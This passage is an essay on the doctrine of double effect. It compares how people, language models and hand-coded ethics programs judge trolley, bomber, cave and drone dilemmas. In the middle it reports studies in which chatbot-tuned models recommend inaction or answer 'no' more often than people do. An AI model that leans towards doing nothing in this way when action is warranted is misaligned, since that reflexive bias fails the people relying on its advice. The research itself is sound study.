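In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park. The renovation deprives residents of the park for a while as a means to better facilities. In some versions the residents keep the park if she does nothing, while in others the city has mandated construction that would close it anyway. In the omission versions, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor doesn't prevent it.

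To check that the outcomes were comparable, the researchers first asked 80 people to rate how good or bad the effects were in ten of the scenarios. They found no credible difference between the means and side-effect versions. Without this check, harsher judgments of harm used as a means might only reflect that the harm itself was worse.

Another 100 people then judged whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm, giving 20 ratings for each of 80 items. All the harms were mild because severe ones had overshadowed other effects in earlier work. The table shows the estimated differences in people's ratings, with 95 percent credible intervals.

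| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable harm | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus failing to act | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People found a harm less permissible when it was a means rather than a side effect, as the doctrine predicts, but whether the harm was avoidable had more than twice the effect. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of acting versus failing to act. However, their interval for the effect on permissibility excludes zero, and the effect is in the opposite direction to the one they predicted.

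GPT-4 answered each item 20 times, and Anthropic's Claude-2.1 five times. Both models also rated harmful means as less permissible and more intended than harmful side effects, and their ratings correlated positively with people's. Their intention ratings matched people's less closely, because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

Both models' ratings varied with the researchers' distinction, but the stories may not capture the doctrine's distinction very well. The means versions of Noor's story contain the phrase "as a means to", so a model could react to those words without working out what causes what. It is also doubtful that the harm in her story is a means. If the residents felt no disappointment, the new facilities would be just as good, so Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test would classify the disappointment as a side effect. The template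 specifies a harm that the act requires, but an act can require a harm without using it, as the tactical bomber's raid may do.

GPT-4 also did not reliably keep the means version and the side-effect version distinct when the researchers asked it to write both together. They had to generate the two separately and supervise that stage themselves.

### The lever and the footbridge

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) used the trolley cases. Seven of the eight models endorsed pulling the lever, and one declined to choose. Six rejected pushing the man off the footbridge, one declined to choose, and Google's Gemini endorsed pushing him. The paper concludes that the models, like people, treated personal force and intention as morally significant.

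As with people, responses to these two cases can't show whether a model dislikes shoving or distinguishes between means and side effects. Loop and Man-in-front would be a better test.

A model could also reject the push because it tends to recommend doing nothing, or because it tends to answer "no". Either tendency would match the doctrine's verdict in Footbridge, Loop and Drop Man, where the doctrine forbids acting. Most of the models endorsed pulling the lever, so neither tendency can have been strong enough to settle every case, but either could still have contributed to the refusals to push.

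### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder measured both tendencies in 2025. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their four studies. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 people from a representative US sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

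In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action would break a moral rule. This is hard to reconcile with the doctrine, which gives no reason to avoid an action merely because it is an action. A second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, found the same tendency.

The third study adapted everyday conflicts from the online forum Reddit. People and the four models judged whether someone was in the wrong for doing something, and whether that person would be in the wrong for not doing it. According to 404 Media, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

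The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developers had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The untuned version did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably come from chatbot training rather than from the model's initial training text, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

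Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of 218 paired dilemmas in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to do it. In the second version, he is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias.

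Among the eight main models, the rate ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 55.0 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Among five additional models, it ranged from 6.0 percent for GPT-4o to 25.2 percent for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17.9 percent. A low rate does not guarantee consistency. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for example, recommended acting in both versions of 22.7 percent of the dilemmas.

The researchers had a language model answer each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, and kept only those where at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models' rates averaged 30 percent on these dilemmas, but about 17 percent on a random sample from the full pool. The study had no human comparison group.

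It is also debatable whether answering "no" to both questions in a pair is a mistake. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, as defenders of double effect often do, can reasonably decline both to order the deer's death and to interfere with it. Because inaction is always the "no" answer in these pairs, a model that merely favours the word "no" would get the same score as one that favours inaction.

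### Word, position and verdict

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these influences in more than 1.35 million trials, using 20 dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with various reasoning settings. Huang asked models either whether they approved of an act or whether they opposed it, so a model that approves should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Huang also reversed the order of the printed options and, in some trials, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

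With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias towards "no" of 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. The word itself accounted for 0.70 and its position on the page for 0.21, although gaps in the usable data make these figures less certain. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposed act. When it reasoned before answering, the overall bias fell by 0.70.

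GPT-5.6-Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, showed little bias (0.08) in the ordinary yes/no test. But with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever course of action that verdict endorsed. Reversing the question and the printed order is therefore not enough to show that a model's answers are free of this bias.

Earlier work had found similar problems. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral A/B questions in English with yes/no versions. Across the models tested, the yes/no format raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent.

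Still, when Huang asked for numerical ratings in 24 different formats, each model's ratings were fairly consistent. In another test, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and a separate model classified them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of these answers, and the median correlation between the resulting verdicts and the ratings was 0.87.

A researcher testing for double effect should therefore use ratings or free answers, and compare matched stories. A constant bias towards "no" affects Loop and Man-in-front equally, so it can't by itself create a difference between them, but it can hide one if it is strong enough to make the model answer "no" to both. Huang's dilemmas compare following a moral rule with doing whatever has the best consequences, so they can't show whether a model distinguishes means from side effects. A model could favour the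 rule in every dilemma even if its answers didn't depend on whether the harm helps bring about the good effect.

### Fitting a principle and applying one

A system's answer can fit the doctrine, meaning that it matches the doctrine's verdict, even if the system did not apply the doctrine by checking its conditions. For example, a lookup table with six entries would give the doctrine's verdicts on all six trolley cases, but it would have no answer for a seventh.

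It is hard to tell whether a model has reasoned about a familiar dilemma, because it may have learned from published discussions that pushing the man is wrong and can repeat this without examining the case. Nineteen of Huang's 20 dilemmas keep their published wording, and Huang considers it plausible that the models encountered the material in training. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* also gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas in the exact words that earlier studies had used with people. Using the same wording makes the comparison with people fairer but increases the risk that a model is repeating its training data.

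A better test would move Loop and Man-in-front to an unfamiliar setting, such as a flooding mine where either a man's body or a boulder blocks the tunnel. If a model's verdict changed with what blocked the water, but not with changes to names or word order, it would be more plausible that the model was distinguishing harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Another rule might still produce the same answers, as with Hauser and colleagues' participants.

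Lee and colleagues tried something closer to applying a principle, using a prompt that told the model to state a general moral principle before answering the question. The table compares this prompt's average results with those of four others, as percentages of the paired dilemmas.

| Instruction | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
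| Think step by step first | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |
| State a principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |

Stating a principle first made the models somewhat more consistent on average, but thinking step by step helped more. It had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-8B, whose share of double inaction rose from 49.1 to 89.6 percent. The researchers presented the two versions of each dilemma separately, so a model could state a different principle each time.

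They then examined the step-by-step reasoning in 517 cases where a model had previously recommended inaction in both versions. The reasoning named an ethical theory or a principle such as justice in 38.1 percent of the cases that became consistent, and in 43.8 percent of the cases where the model switched to acting in both versions, which is just as inconsistent as inaction in both. So naming a principle does not guarantee that the model applies it the same way to both versions.

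In *CORDA* (2026), the prompt can include a ranked list of principles that the model must follow strictly. In the Footbridge example, the highest rule prohibits direct physical harm to humans, and the next requires the model to minimise the number of people harmed. A model that obeys will not push the man, but it need not consider whether his body is a means of saving the five. A refusal to answer counts as choosing the default outcome, so a model that refused every question would also appear to follow the rule in this example. Researchers could adapt the method to double effect by putting the doctrine's four conditions in the prompt and testing the model on matched pairs.

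### Compared with the coded programs

The most obvious advantage of a language model is that it can take a dilemma written in English and fill in the unstated facts. In the coded programs, the programmer translates the story and supplies those facts, and often settles the verdict in doing so, as when Pereira and Saptawijaya left out the fact that Jack was standing on the track. But a language model's output might not show which facts it has filled in. If it has wrongly added that Jack's body slows the trolley, its verdict may be wrong for a reason no one can see.

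A coded verdict is easier to trace than a language model's. HERA lists the conditions that an act violates, and a reader can follow each one back to an equation. A language model can also write out reasons, but the process that generates them is as opaque as the one behind its answer, and they may not be what produced that answer.

The coded programs are also more stable than language models. They return the same verdict every time they run on the same description, and rewording the English story has no effect unless the programmer changes the code. Rewording the code, however, can matter a great deal. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program, for instance, including the victim's name in the name of the act could make the program treat a side effect as a means. A programmer can trace this kind of mistake to a particular line and fix it for every later run. A tester who finds that a new wording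 changes a language model's answer may not learn why.

In a combined system, a language model could turn the story into facts and causal rules, and a coded test could then check the doctrine's conditions. For Loop, the model would need to write the rule `five_saved <- man_hit`. If it instead wrote `five_saved <- trolley_on_side_track`, the rule for Bystander, the counterfactual test would permit Ned to throw the switch. The coded test could not detect this error, but a person who knew the story could.

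GPT-4 had difficulty writing separate means and side-effect stories, so this translation into rules is probably the step to test first. A tester could give the model 20 wordings of Loop and count how often it produced an equivalent set of rules. The same test on Man-in-front would show whether the rules changed when a rock, rather than the man, stopped the trolley.

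## Objections to the doctrine, tested on the programs

Someone has to specify which event is the harm before a program can test whether that harm is a means. In the Loop case, naming the man's death instead of the collision as the harm reversed the verdict of Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test. Philosophers had found this weakness, called the closeness problem, in the doctrine itself long before anyone programmed it.

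### The cave and the bomber

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes a party of cave explorers whose leader, a fat man, gets stuck in the mouth of the cave on the way out. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". On this argument, his death would be a side effect, and the doctrine could permit the explosion. Foot calls this version of the doctrine ridiculous.

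Foot was responding to a real dispute. Catholic moralists held that a surgeon may not crush an unborn child's skull to save a woman in labour, because he would intend the child's death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the death is not strictly a means to saving her. Foot answered that the crushing and the death are one event under two descriptions, and that even if they are two events, they are much too close for the doctrine to separate. But she admitted that the doctrine's defenders would find it hard to specify how close two events must be for this to apply.

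In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett made the problem worse by trying to define intention precisely. He proposed asking each bomber whether he would still have flown if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else changes. If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still expects the raid to lower morale, so both men fly. If everything connected with the deaths changes, neither flies, because the tactical bomber would infer from the lack of deaths that his bombs would miss the factory. The question separates the two men only if the change carries forward to the effects of the deaths but not back to their causes, as in Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals.

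Bennett then applied his question more strictly. The terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only until the war ends, so that the enemy believes they are dead. He would still bomb them if he thought they would come back to life afterwards, so by this test he doesn't intend their deaths.

Bennett finds this result absurd but sees no principled way to avoid it. It doesn't help to say that anyone who intends a temporary effect also intends the permanent one he knows will follow. Suppose a politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December, knowing that the union will never recover. He needs only one month of disorder, and that seems to be all he intends. Bennett concludes that a concept with such erratic results should not carry moral weight.

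Self-defence raises the same difficulty. Jeff McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) considers a person who can stop a potentially lethal attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas can say that she intends to incapacitate him and merely foresees that he will burn to death. If that description is acceptable, it is hard to find a killing that the doctrine would forbid.

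### Why the programs still forbid the push

In Footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, and his death contributes nothing to stopping it. Ian could therefore make an excuse like the explorers', that he intended only to put a large object in the trolley's path. All the programs run on this case still classify the push as impermissible, but for different reasons.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's early rules check only whether a human stops the trolley and somebody dies, not whether the death helps. In Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program, a single event, the crash, both saves the five and kills the man. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test removes the man's body along with his death.

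None of the three programs contains an argument that Ian intends the man to die. Their programmers dealt with the closeness problem when they decided what to group together, even if they weren't thinking of that problem.

### Splitting the crash

The 2015 program shows most clearly how much depends on this grouping. Suppose a programmer replaces the single crash that Berreby and colleagues describe with two automatic events, a hit and a death:

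```
precondition(on(G,B), hit(G,B)).
precondition(on(train,B), hit(G,B)).
effect(hit(G,B), neg(on(train,B))).
effect(hit(G,B), struck(G)).

precondition(struck(G), die(G)).
precondition(alive(G), die(G)).
effect(die(G), neg(alive(G))).
```

G is a person or group, B is a section of track, and `neg` means the event ends the fluent. The hit replaces the crash as the event that has priority over running on. The story is otherwise the same. After the push, the trolley hits the man at time 2, and he dies at time 3.

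The following verdicts come from applying the published rules by hand. Berreby and colleagues did not report them. In the trolley world, only an event that ends somebody's life is undesirable.

| Event | Undesirable? | Prevents the deaths of the five? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, as published | Yes | Yes |
| Hit | No | Yes |
| Death | Yes | No |

The rule against using a harm applies only if a single event has "yes" in both columns. The crash in the published version does, but neither of the new events does, so the push passes. It also passes the other conditions, because pushing in itself ends no right and one death does not outweigh five. The program now permits Ian to push the man, although the new description is, if anything, more accurate than the old one.

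One repair is to add a right not to be struck. The hit then becomes undesirable, and the program forbids the push again. It still permits Hank to throw the switch, because the hit on the side track prevents nothing. This is Mikhail's solution, which treats the collision as a battery. But the rule ignores how severe the hit is, so it would also forbid a push that saved five people and left the man with only a bruise.

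Another repair takes up Foot's suggestion that the death is too close to the hit. The programmer could make an event undesirable if it leads to an undesirable one:

```
undesirable(E) <- consequence(E,E1), undesirable(E1).
```

This rule forbids the push, but the program would now also forbid Hank to throw the switch, because that leads to a death too. If we limit the rule to events that come immediately before the death, the hit is undesirable but throwing the switch is not, which is the answer we want.

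However, what the limit catches depends on how finely the programmer divides the story. If the program includes the man bleeding before he dies, the hit comes two events before the death, and the rule misses it. A two-event limit would catch the hit, but it would also catch the switch in a simpler description where the man stands on the first section of the side track and dies directly from the hit. No fixed limit works for every description, so a defender of the doctrine who relies on closeness needs a measure that does not depend on how the story is divided.

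### Constitution and direct agency

In *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, FitzPatrick (2006) distinguishes harms that are merely caused by what the agent intends from harms that are constituted by it. Being blown to pieces is what a man's death in an explosion consists in, not a separate cause of it like throwing a switch. The explorers therefore can't intend to blow the man to pieces without intending his death. A programmer could represent this in the event calculus by making the death an effect of the explosion itself and keeping separate events for harms that follow later.

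This works well for the cave but is less convincing for Footbridge. The man might live for an hour after the trolley hits him, in which case the collision causes his death rather than constituting it. A defender could reply that the collision does constitute a grave injury, and that intending a grave injury is bad enough. That seems right, but then the ban no longer depends on whether Ian intends the man to die.

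Charles Fried argued that stabbing a man or blowing him to atoms just *is* harming him, so nobody can intend either act without intending the harm. Bennett objects that two descriptions can fit the same act even if the agent intends only what one of them describes. For example, a man who kills his wife by pulling a trigger may intend to pull the trigger but not to kill her.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to do without closeness by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. Agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. The harm itself need not be useful or intended. The terror bomber's agency is therefore direct even if he needs the civilians only to seem dead, and Ian's is direct too. The tactical bomber's and Hank's are indirect.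 For Quinn, direct agency is harder to justify because it treats the victim as available for the agent's purposes. He requires a larger benefit to justify it, but does not forbid it absolutely.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, answer with a story set in a library. Jack wants to ask Mary out but would feel awkward doing it in front of Sam, so he lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse. A drunken driver kills Sam on his way there. Jack's agency is direct, because he deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose and Sam died as a result, yet Jack did nothing like what the doctrine condemns.

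Quinn could reply that the harm must come from exactly the feature of Sam's involvement that served Jack's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served that purpose, but the drive killed him. Fischer and colleagues point out that this reply also excuses Bennett's bomber, because the civilians' seeming dead serves his purpose and what kills them does not. Excusing Jack and condemning the bomber again requires a judgment about closeness. Quinn could instead require that the agent foresee the harm, which would clear Jack without clearing the bomber. But this would change his definition, which doesn't include foresight.

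Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's removal test resembles Quinn's proposal because it checks whether the agent needs the *person* rather than the harm. If we delete the civilians from the terror bomber's story, nobody is left to seem dead and the plan fails, so the test forbids the raid. But the test gives the wrong answer in Foot's cave, as it did on the overloaded boat, because the fat man is an obstacle. Without him the explorers can walk out, so the program permits the dynamite. The test also clears Jack, because Sam was in the way too.

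The table compares the approaches on the three cases. Except for the published verdicts on the push, the entries come from analysis by hand. This analysis assumes that the benefit is large enough and, for the bomber, that the 2015 program counts peace as a right, which makes the enemy's surrender desirable.

| Case | 2015 rules, harm and means in one event | 2015 rules, two events | Counterfactual test applied to the death | 2017 removal test |
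|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian pushes the man | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The bomber needs civilians to seem dead | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The explorers use the dynamite | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Merging events gives the intuitive answer in all three, but the programmer has to know which events to merge.

Alexander Pruss's *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a case with nothing to merge. A magnate tells you to sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first one you see is the zookeeper, and you kill him. You could say that you intended to kill a mammal, and that his being human was irrelevant to you. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test of intention would accept this excuse, because their logic treats "the first mammal" and "the zookeeper" as distinct in statements about what you intend,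 as it did with "Moe" and "the owner of the knife".

The paper's test for means would still count the zookeeper's death as a means. The paper gives a version of the test for descriptions in which one thing can have two names. This version deletes every statement that contains either name, and without the zookeeper there is no first mammal to kill.

Defenders of the doctrine are still trying to solve the problem, as Stuchlik (2021) does in *The Closeness Problem*, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. The programs add a practical reason to want a general criterion, because without one, two programmers can accurately describe the same push in different ways and get opposite verdicts from the same moral rules.

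### Loop and the track that nobody uses

Thomson used Loop as an argument against the doctrine. If Hank may turn the trolley in Bystander, she reasoned, he may still turn it when we add track that leads from behind the man back to the five. But with the extra track, hitting the man becomes a means of saving the five, so the doctrine has to forbid the turn it permitted in Bystander.

The 2015 program makes her point unusually precise. When the agent throws the switch, the same events happen at the same times in Bystander and Loop. The verdict changes only because of a line in the program that describes where the trolley would have gone next.

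Whether an act prevents a death depends on what would otherwise have happened, so track the trolley never touches could make an act wrong, strange as that may seem. After Ian pushes the man, the trolley never reaches the track between the man and the five, but without that track his body would not save anybody. Anyone who says that Ian uses the man to save the five is already relying on unused track. Thomson's argument therefore also needs the claim that turning the trolley in Loop is permissible.

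According to Otsuka, most moral philosophers think it is permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, and a small majority of Hauser and colleagues' participants agreed. But Improbable Research's *Quoth the philosopher* (2013) quotes Liao on a study he carried out with Alex Wiegmann, Joshua Alexander and Gerard Vong, which found that people's intuitions about Loop vary with the context in which they consider it. They argued that this undermines the use of those intuitions as evidence. If they are right, Thomson's case against the doctrine is weaker, and whether a program matches the majority on Loop is a poor test of the program.

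The story is also ambiguous about whether the track loops in one direction or both. *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa* (Pruss, 2022) describes a loop that works in both directions, so that a trolley going past the five would come round and hit the one. The man is therefore in the trolley's path from the start, and only the bodies of the five protect him. Pruss (2023) distinguishes this version from one in which only the man's track leads back. By hand analysis, the 2015 rules and the counterfactual test forbid turning the trolley in both versions, because the man's body is used to shield the five in each. That the five would also have shielded him doesn't change this result, though it might make turning the trolley seem fairer.

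Kamm accepts that turning the trolley in Loop is permissible and tries to explain why pushing the man in Footbridge is not. HERA's models show little difference between the two cases, because the same equations describe both. The collision happens if the agent acts, and the five die unless it happens. A modeller could separate the cases by giving the shove a negative utility in itself. But Drop Man also has these equations, and there Victor only throws a switch, as Ned does in Loop. To permit Ned's act and forbid Victor's, the model needs more detail, such as that Ned moves the trolley towards a man already in place, while Victor moves the man into the path of a trolley already coming.

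Pereira and Saptawijaya's triple-effect programs use this kind of difference when they check whether somebody put the man on the track. A moral principle can reasonably take it into account, but it doesn't capture Kamm's distinction, which is about why the agent acts rather than what he moves. Bennett's question about the bombers doesn't capture her distinction either, because, like Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' test, it concerns only what the agent would otherwise have done.

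Liao doubts that Kamm's distinction applies to Loop and also questions whether it has any moral significance. The programs cannot settle whether it has moral significance, and no program yet represents the distinction directly. Anyone writing one would have to say what makes it true that Ned acts *because* the trolley will hit the man and not *in order that* it will. The answer would have to be a fact about Ned other than what he would have done in different circumstances.

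### Does intention affect permissibility?

Other critics accept that the two bombers have different intentions but deny that this affects what either may do. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be odd to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own intentions.

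T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion in 2008. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bad intention can show a flaw in how an agent deliberated, but cannot make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Bennett also holds that intentions matter when we judge people for what they have done, not when we decide what to do.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's two self-driving cars are a good test of this objection. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that the ordinary car complies with the doctrine and the other does not. They stipulate that the cars have the same utility function, which is consistent with one of them liking to kill dogs if the function records how good or bad an outcome is rather than the car's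 own preferences.

Under the doctrine, the dog-hater had no permissible option, because its only alternative to hitting the dog was to hit the human, which fails the proportionality condition. If engineers used the doctrine to block impermissible acts, they would have to decide what the car does when every option is blocked. Surely it should hit the dog. A passenger who had to instruct the car would tell it to do so without asking about its motives, just as we would advise the pilot without asking about his.

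A defender can reply that the car should hit the dog *for a different reason*, namely to spare the human. That may be the right ideal for a person, but people can't choose their intentions at will, and neither can a car in an emergency.

A better reply is that intentions affect what an agent does next. Foot notes that if the man on the narrow track finds a foothold and survives, the driver of the tram does not get out and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who has an innocent man executed to calm a mob has to make sure that he dies. The dog-hater is similarly dangerous to a dog beside an empty road. This is a strong reason not to sell the car, but a weaker reason to call its act in the emergency impermissible. Bennett points out that the doctrine is supposed to hold even when the outcomes are certain and nobody needs a second attempt.

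Engineers could therefore judge the act and the system separately. For the act, they would check whether anything forbids it, whether it does enough good and whether it uses a harm as a means. Both cars would pass. They would then check the system's intentions, and only the dog-hater would fail. Ideally, the second check would cover every situation the car might meet. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss such a requirement, but the version of their logic they used cannot express it.

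Quinn defends the doctrine by arguing that an agent who treats someone as available for his purposes wrongs that person. This might seem to explain why intention matters to the act as well. Reibetanz (1998) objects that people can also have these objectionable reasons for doing things that seem permissible. Quinn's explanation would then condemn those acts, including some that the doctrine is supposed to permit.

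Defenders can also point out that most people are convinced that terror bombing is wrong in a way that some tactical bombing is not, even when both kill the same number of people. Critics who say that intention is irrelevant have to explain this difference in another way or deny that it exists.

Empirical research also gives a reason to avoid relying on intention. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose an agent diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and kills a workman. Many people might say that he intended the death, but not if he had diverted the trolley to save five people. The counterfactual test treats the death as a side effect in both cases, and the proportionality condition then determines whether saving the wildflower justifies it. A programmer who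 labels each killing by hand may instead label it according to whether it seems wrong.

Several of the programs check only what causes what, which offers a way to keep the doctrine without intention. Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program, for example, would give both cars the same verdict. But this changes the doctrine, because the programs' rules treat any harm that happens to be useful as a means. If surrender counts as desirable, the rules forbid a tactical raid whose civilian deaths also frighten the enemy into surrendering sooner, even if the bomber did not rely on that effect.

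The same raid passes the counterfactual test if the programmer names destroying the factory as the goal and fails if the programmer names terrorizing the enemy. A causal test forbids too much if it doesn't include a goal. Adding a goal makes the test open to Thomson and Scanlon's objection again, because the goal is the agent's intention.

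## What is left to the modeller and to judgement

Even with a good test for whether a harm is a means to the good effect, a programmer has to decide which facts to describe, which of them are bad, and how much good is needed to outweigh the bad ones. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) formalized double effect in *Embedded ethics* and looked for where such decisions enter the formalization.

Their model describes a situation as a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as five people being alive or dead. Every decision leads to an event that may change some of the facts. The modeller marks the resulting facts as positive or negative, and the decision itself as good, neutral or bad. A decision is acceptable if it meets three rules:

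1. The decision is good or neutral.
2. No negative fact is a means to a positive one.
3. The negative facts are proportional to the positive ones.

The model leaves out what the agent wants, because the modellers assume that nobody would design a machine to wish for harm. It also does not work out what is a means to what, so for Footbridge the modellers state that the man's death leads to the survival of the five.

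Doing nothing counts as a decision too, with surprising results in Footbridge:

| Decision | Good or neutral? | Free of harmful means? | Proportional? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | No | No | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Unacceptable |

If Ian does nothing, the heavy man lives and five people die. Five deaths are out of proportion to one life, so Ian has no acceptable option. Most defenders of the doctrine would reject this conclusion, because they apply the doctrine only to harm that an agent brings about, and Ian does not bring about the five deaths by doing nothing. A modeller who agreed with them could exempt inaction from the proportionality rule, which would permit Ian to do nothing.

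### The drone dilemma

In the main test case of Bonnemains and colleagues, a military drone is on its way to destroy an enemy missile launcher that is programmed to attack an important ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, a missile is fired at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile with its body, but then it cannot protect the factory. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher while the missile harms the civilians.

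| | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Positive facts | Civilians safe | Drone intact, goal reached, factory safe |
| Negative facts | Drone destroyed, goal not reached, factory threatened | Civilians harmed |
| Nature of the decision | Good | Good |
| Harm as a means? | Yes, the drone's destruction | No |
| Proportional? | Yes | Depends on the criterion |
| Verdict | Unacceptable | Acceptable or unacceptable |

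To apply the proportionality rule, the modellers first compare single facts. They assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to the safety of the factory, but not to keeping the drone intact. They then try two criteria for comparing whole sets of facts. Under EachForOne, every negative fact must be proportional to at least one positive fact. Destroying the launcher passes because the factory's safety is enough to justify the harm. Under OneForEach, every positive fact must have at least one negative fact that is proportional to it. Destroying the launcher fails because the harm to the civilians is not proportional to keeping the drone intact.

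OneForEach has the odd consequence that a decision can fail because it does additional good. Destroying the launcher fails when the positive facts include "drone intact" and "goal reached", but it passes if the modeller deletes those two and leaves only the factory's safety.

Extra harm can also help a decision pass. In another example, Bonnemains and colleagues add the harm that Ian becomes a murderer, and assume that saving five people does not justify it. The push then fails under EachForOne. It passes under OneForEach, where one proportionate harm is enough, because the man's death is proportionate to saving the five. OneForEach would also pass a massacre that the factory's safety could not justify, if the same decision caused a minor harm that it could justify, such as scratched paint on a truck.

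EachForOne avoids both problems, but it compares the harms one at a time without adding them up, so under this criterion, if the factory's safety justifies harming one village, it also justifies harming ten. Neither criterion is a good interpretation of proportionality, though this is hard to notice from the English phrase "a proportionately grave reason".

### Does a wrecked drone count as a harm?

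The verdict on blocking the missile depends on marking the drone's destruction as negative, a choice that is easy to overlook. The next table shows the verdicts if the modeller changes this choice, or changes the assumption that the factory's safety can justify harming civilians. All the verdicts use EachForOne, and those below the first row come from applying the rules by hand.

| Change to the model | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
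|---|---|---|
| None | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| The drone's destruction is neutral | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The factory cannot justify harming civilians | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Both changes | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

These two decisions are enough to produce every possible pair of verdicts, and neither involves the doctrine's distinction between means and side effects. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. Govindarajulu and colleagues added an exception for self-sacrifice to their version, but it would not permit the sacrifice here, because blocking the missile also exposes the factory, so the bad effects are not confined to the drone.

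Bonnemains and colleagues list many other choices that a person has to make, such as selecting and calibrating the sensors that supply the facts. Whether a decision is good or bad in itself can also depend on the context. For example, reporting a criminal is different from reporting someone to the authorities in 1945. They conclude that formalization makes it possible to locate subjectivity but doesn't remove it.

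To keep the list of facts short, they include only facts that the agent's decision changes. Whether the man on the footbridge has agreed to be pushed is settled before Ian decides, so this policy would leave out his consent, a consequence they do not discuss.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Most of the trolley programs judge proportionality by counting deaths, which makes it look simpler than it is. Bonnemains and colleagues criticize Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program for relying on numbers alone, although they also assume in their own model that all human lives have equal value. Even if that assumption is right, counting deaths can leave out other things that matter.

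Consent is one of them. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, points out that a program with a simple rule against harm would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient. A programmer could add an exception to the event calculus version of the trolley cases:

```
undesirable(hit(X)) <- person(X), not consents(X).
```

This rule assumes that a person has not consented unless the description implies otherwise, which seems the right default. But the programmer still has to say what counts as consent. A man has not consented in the relevant sense if he agrees to be pushed because Ian has threatened his family, or because he thinks the trolley is made of foam.

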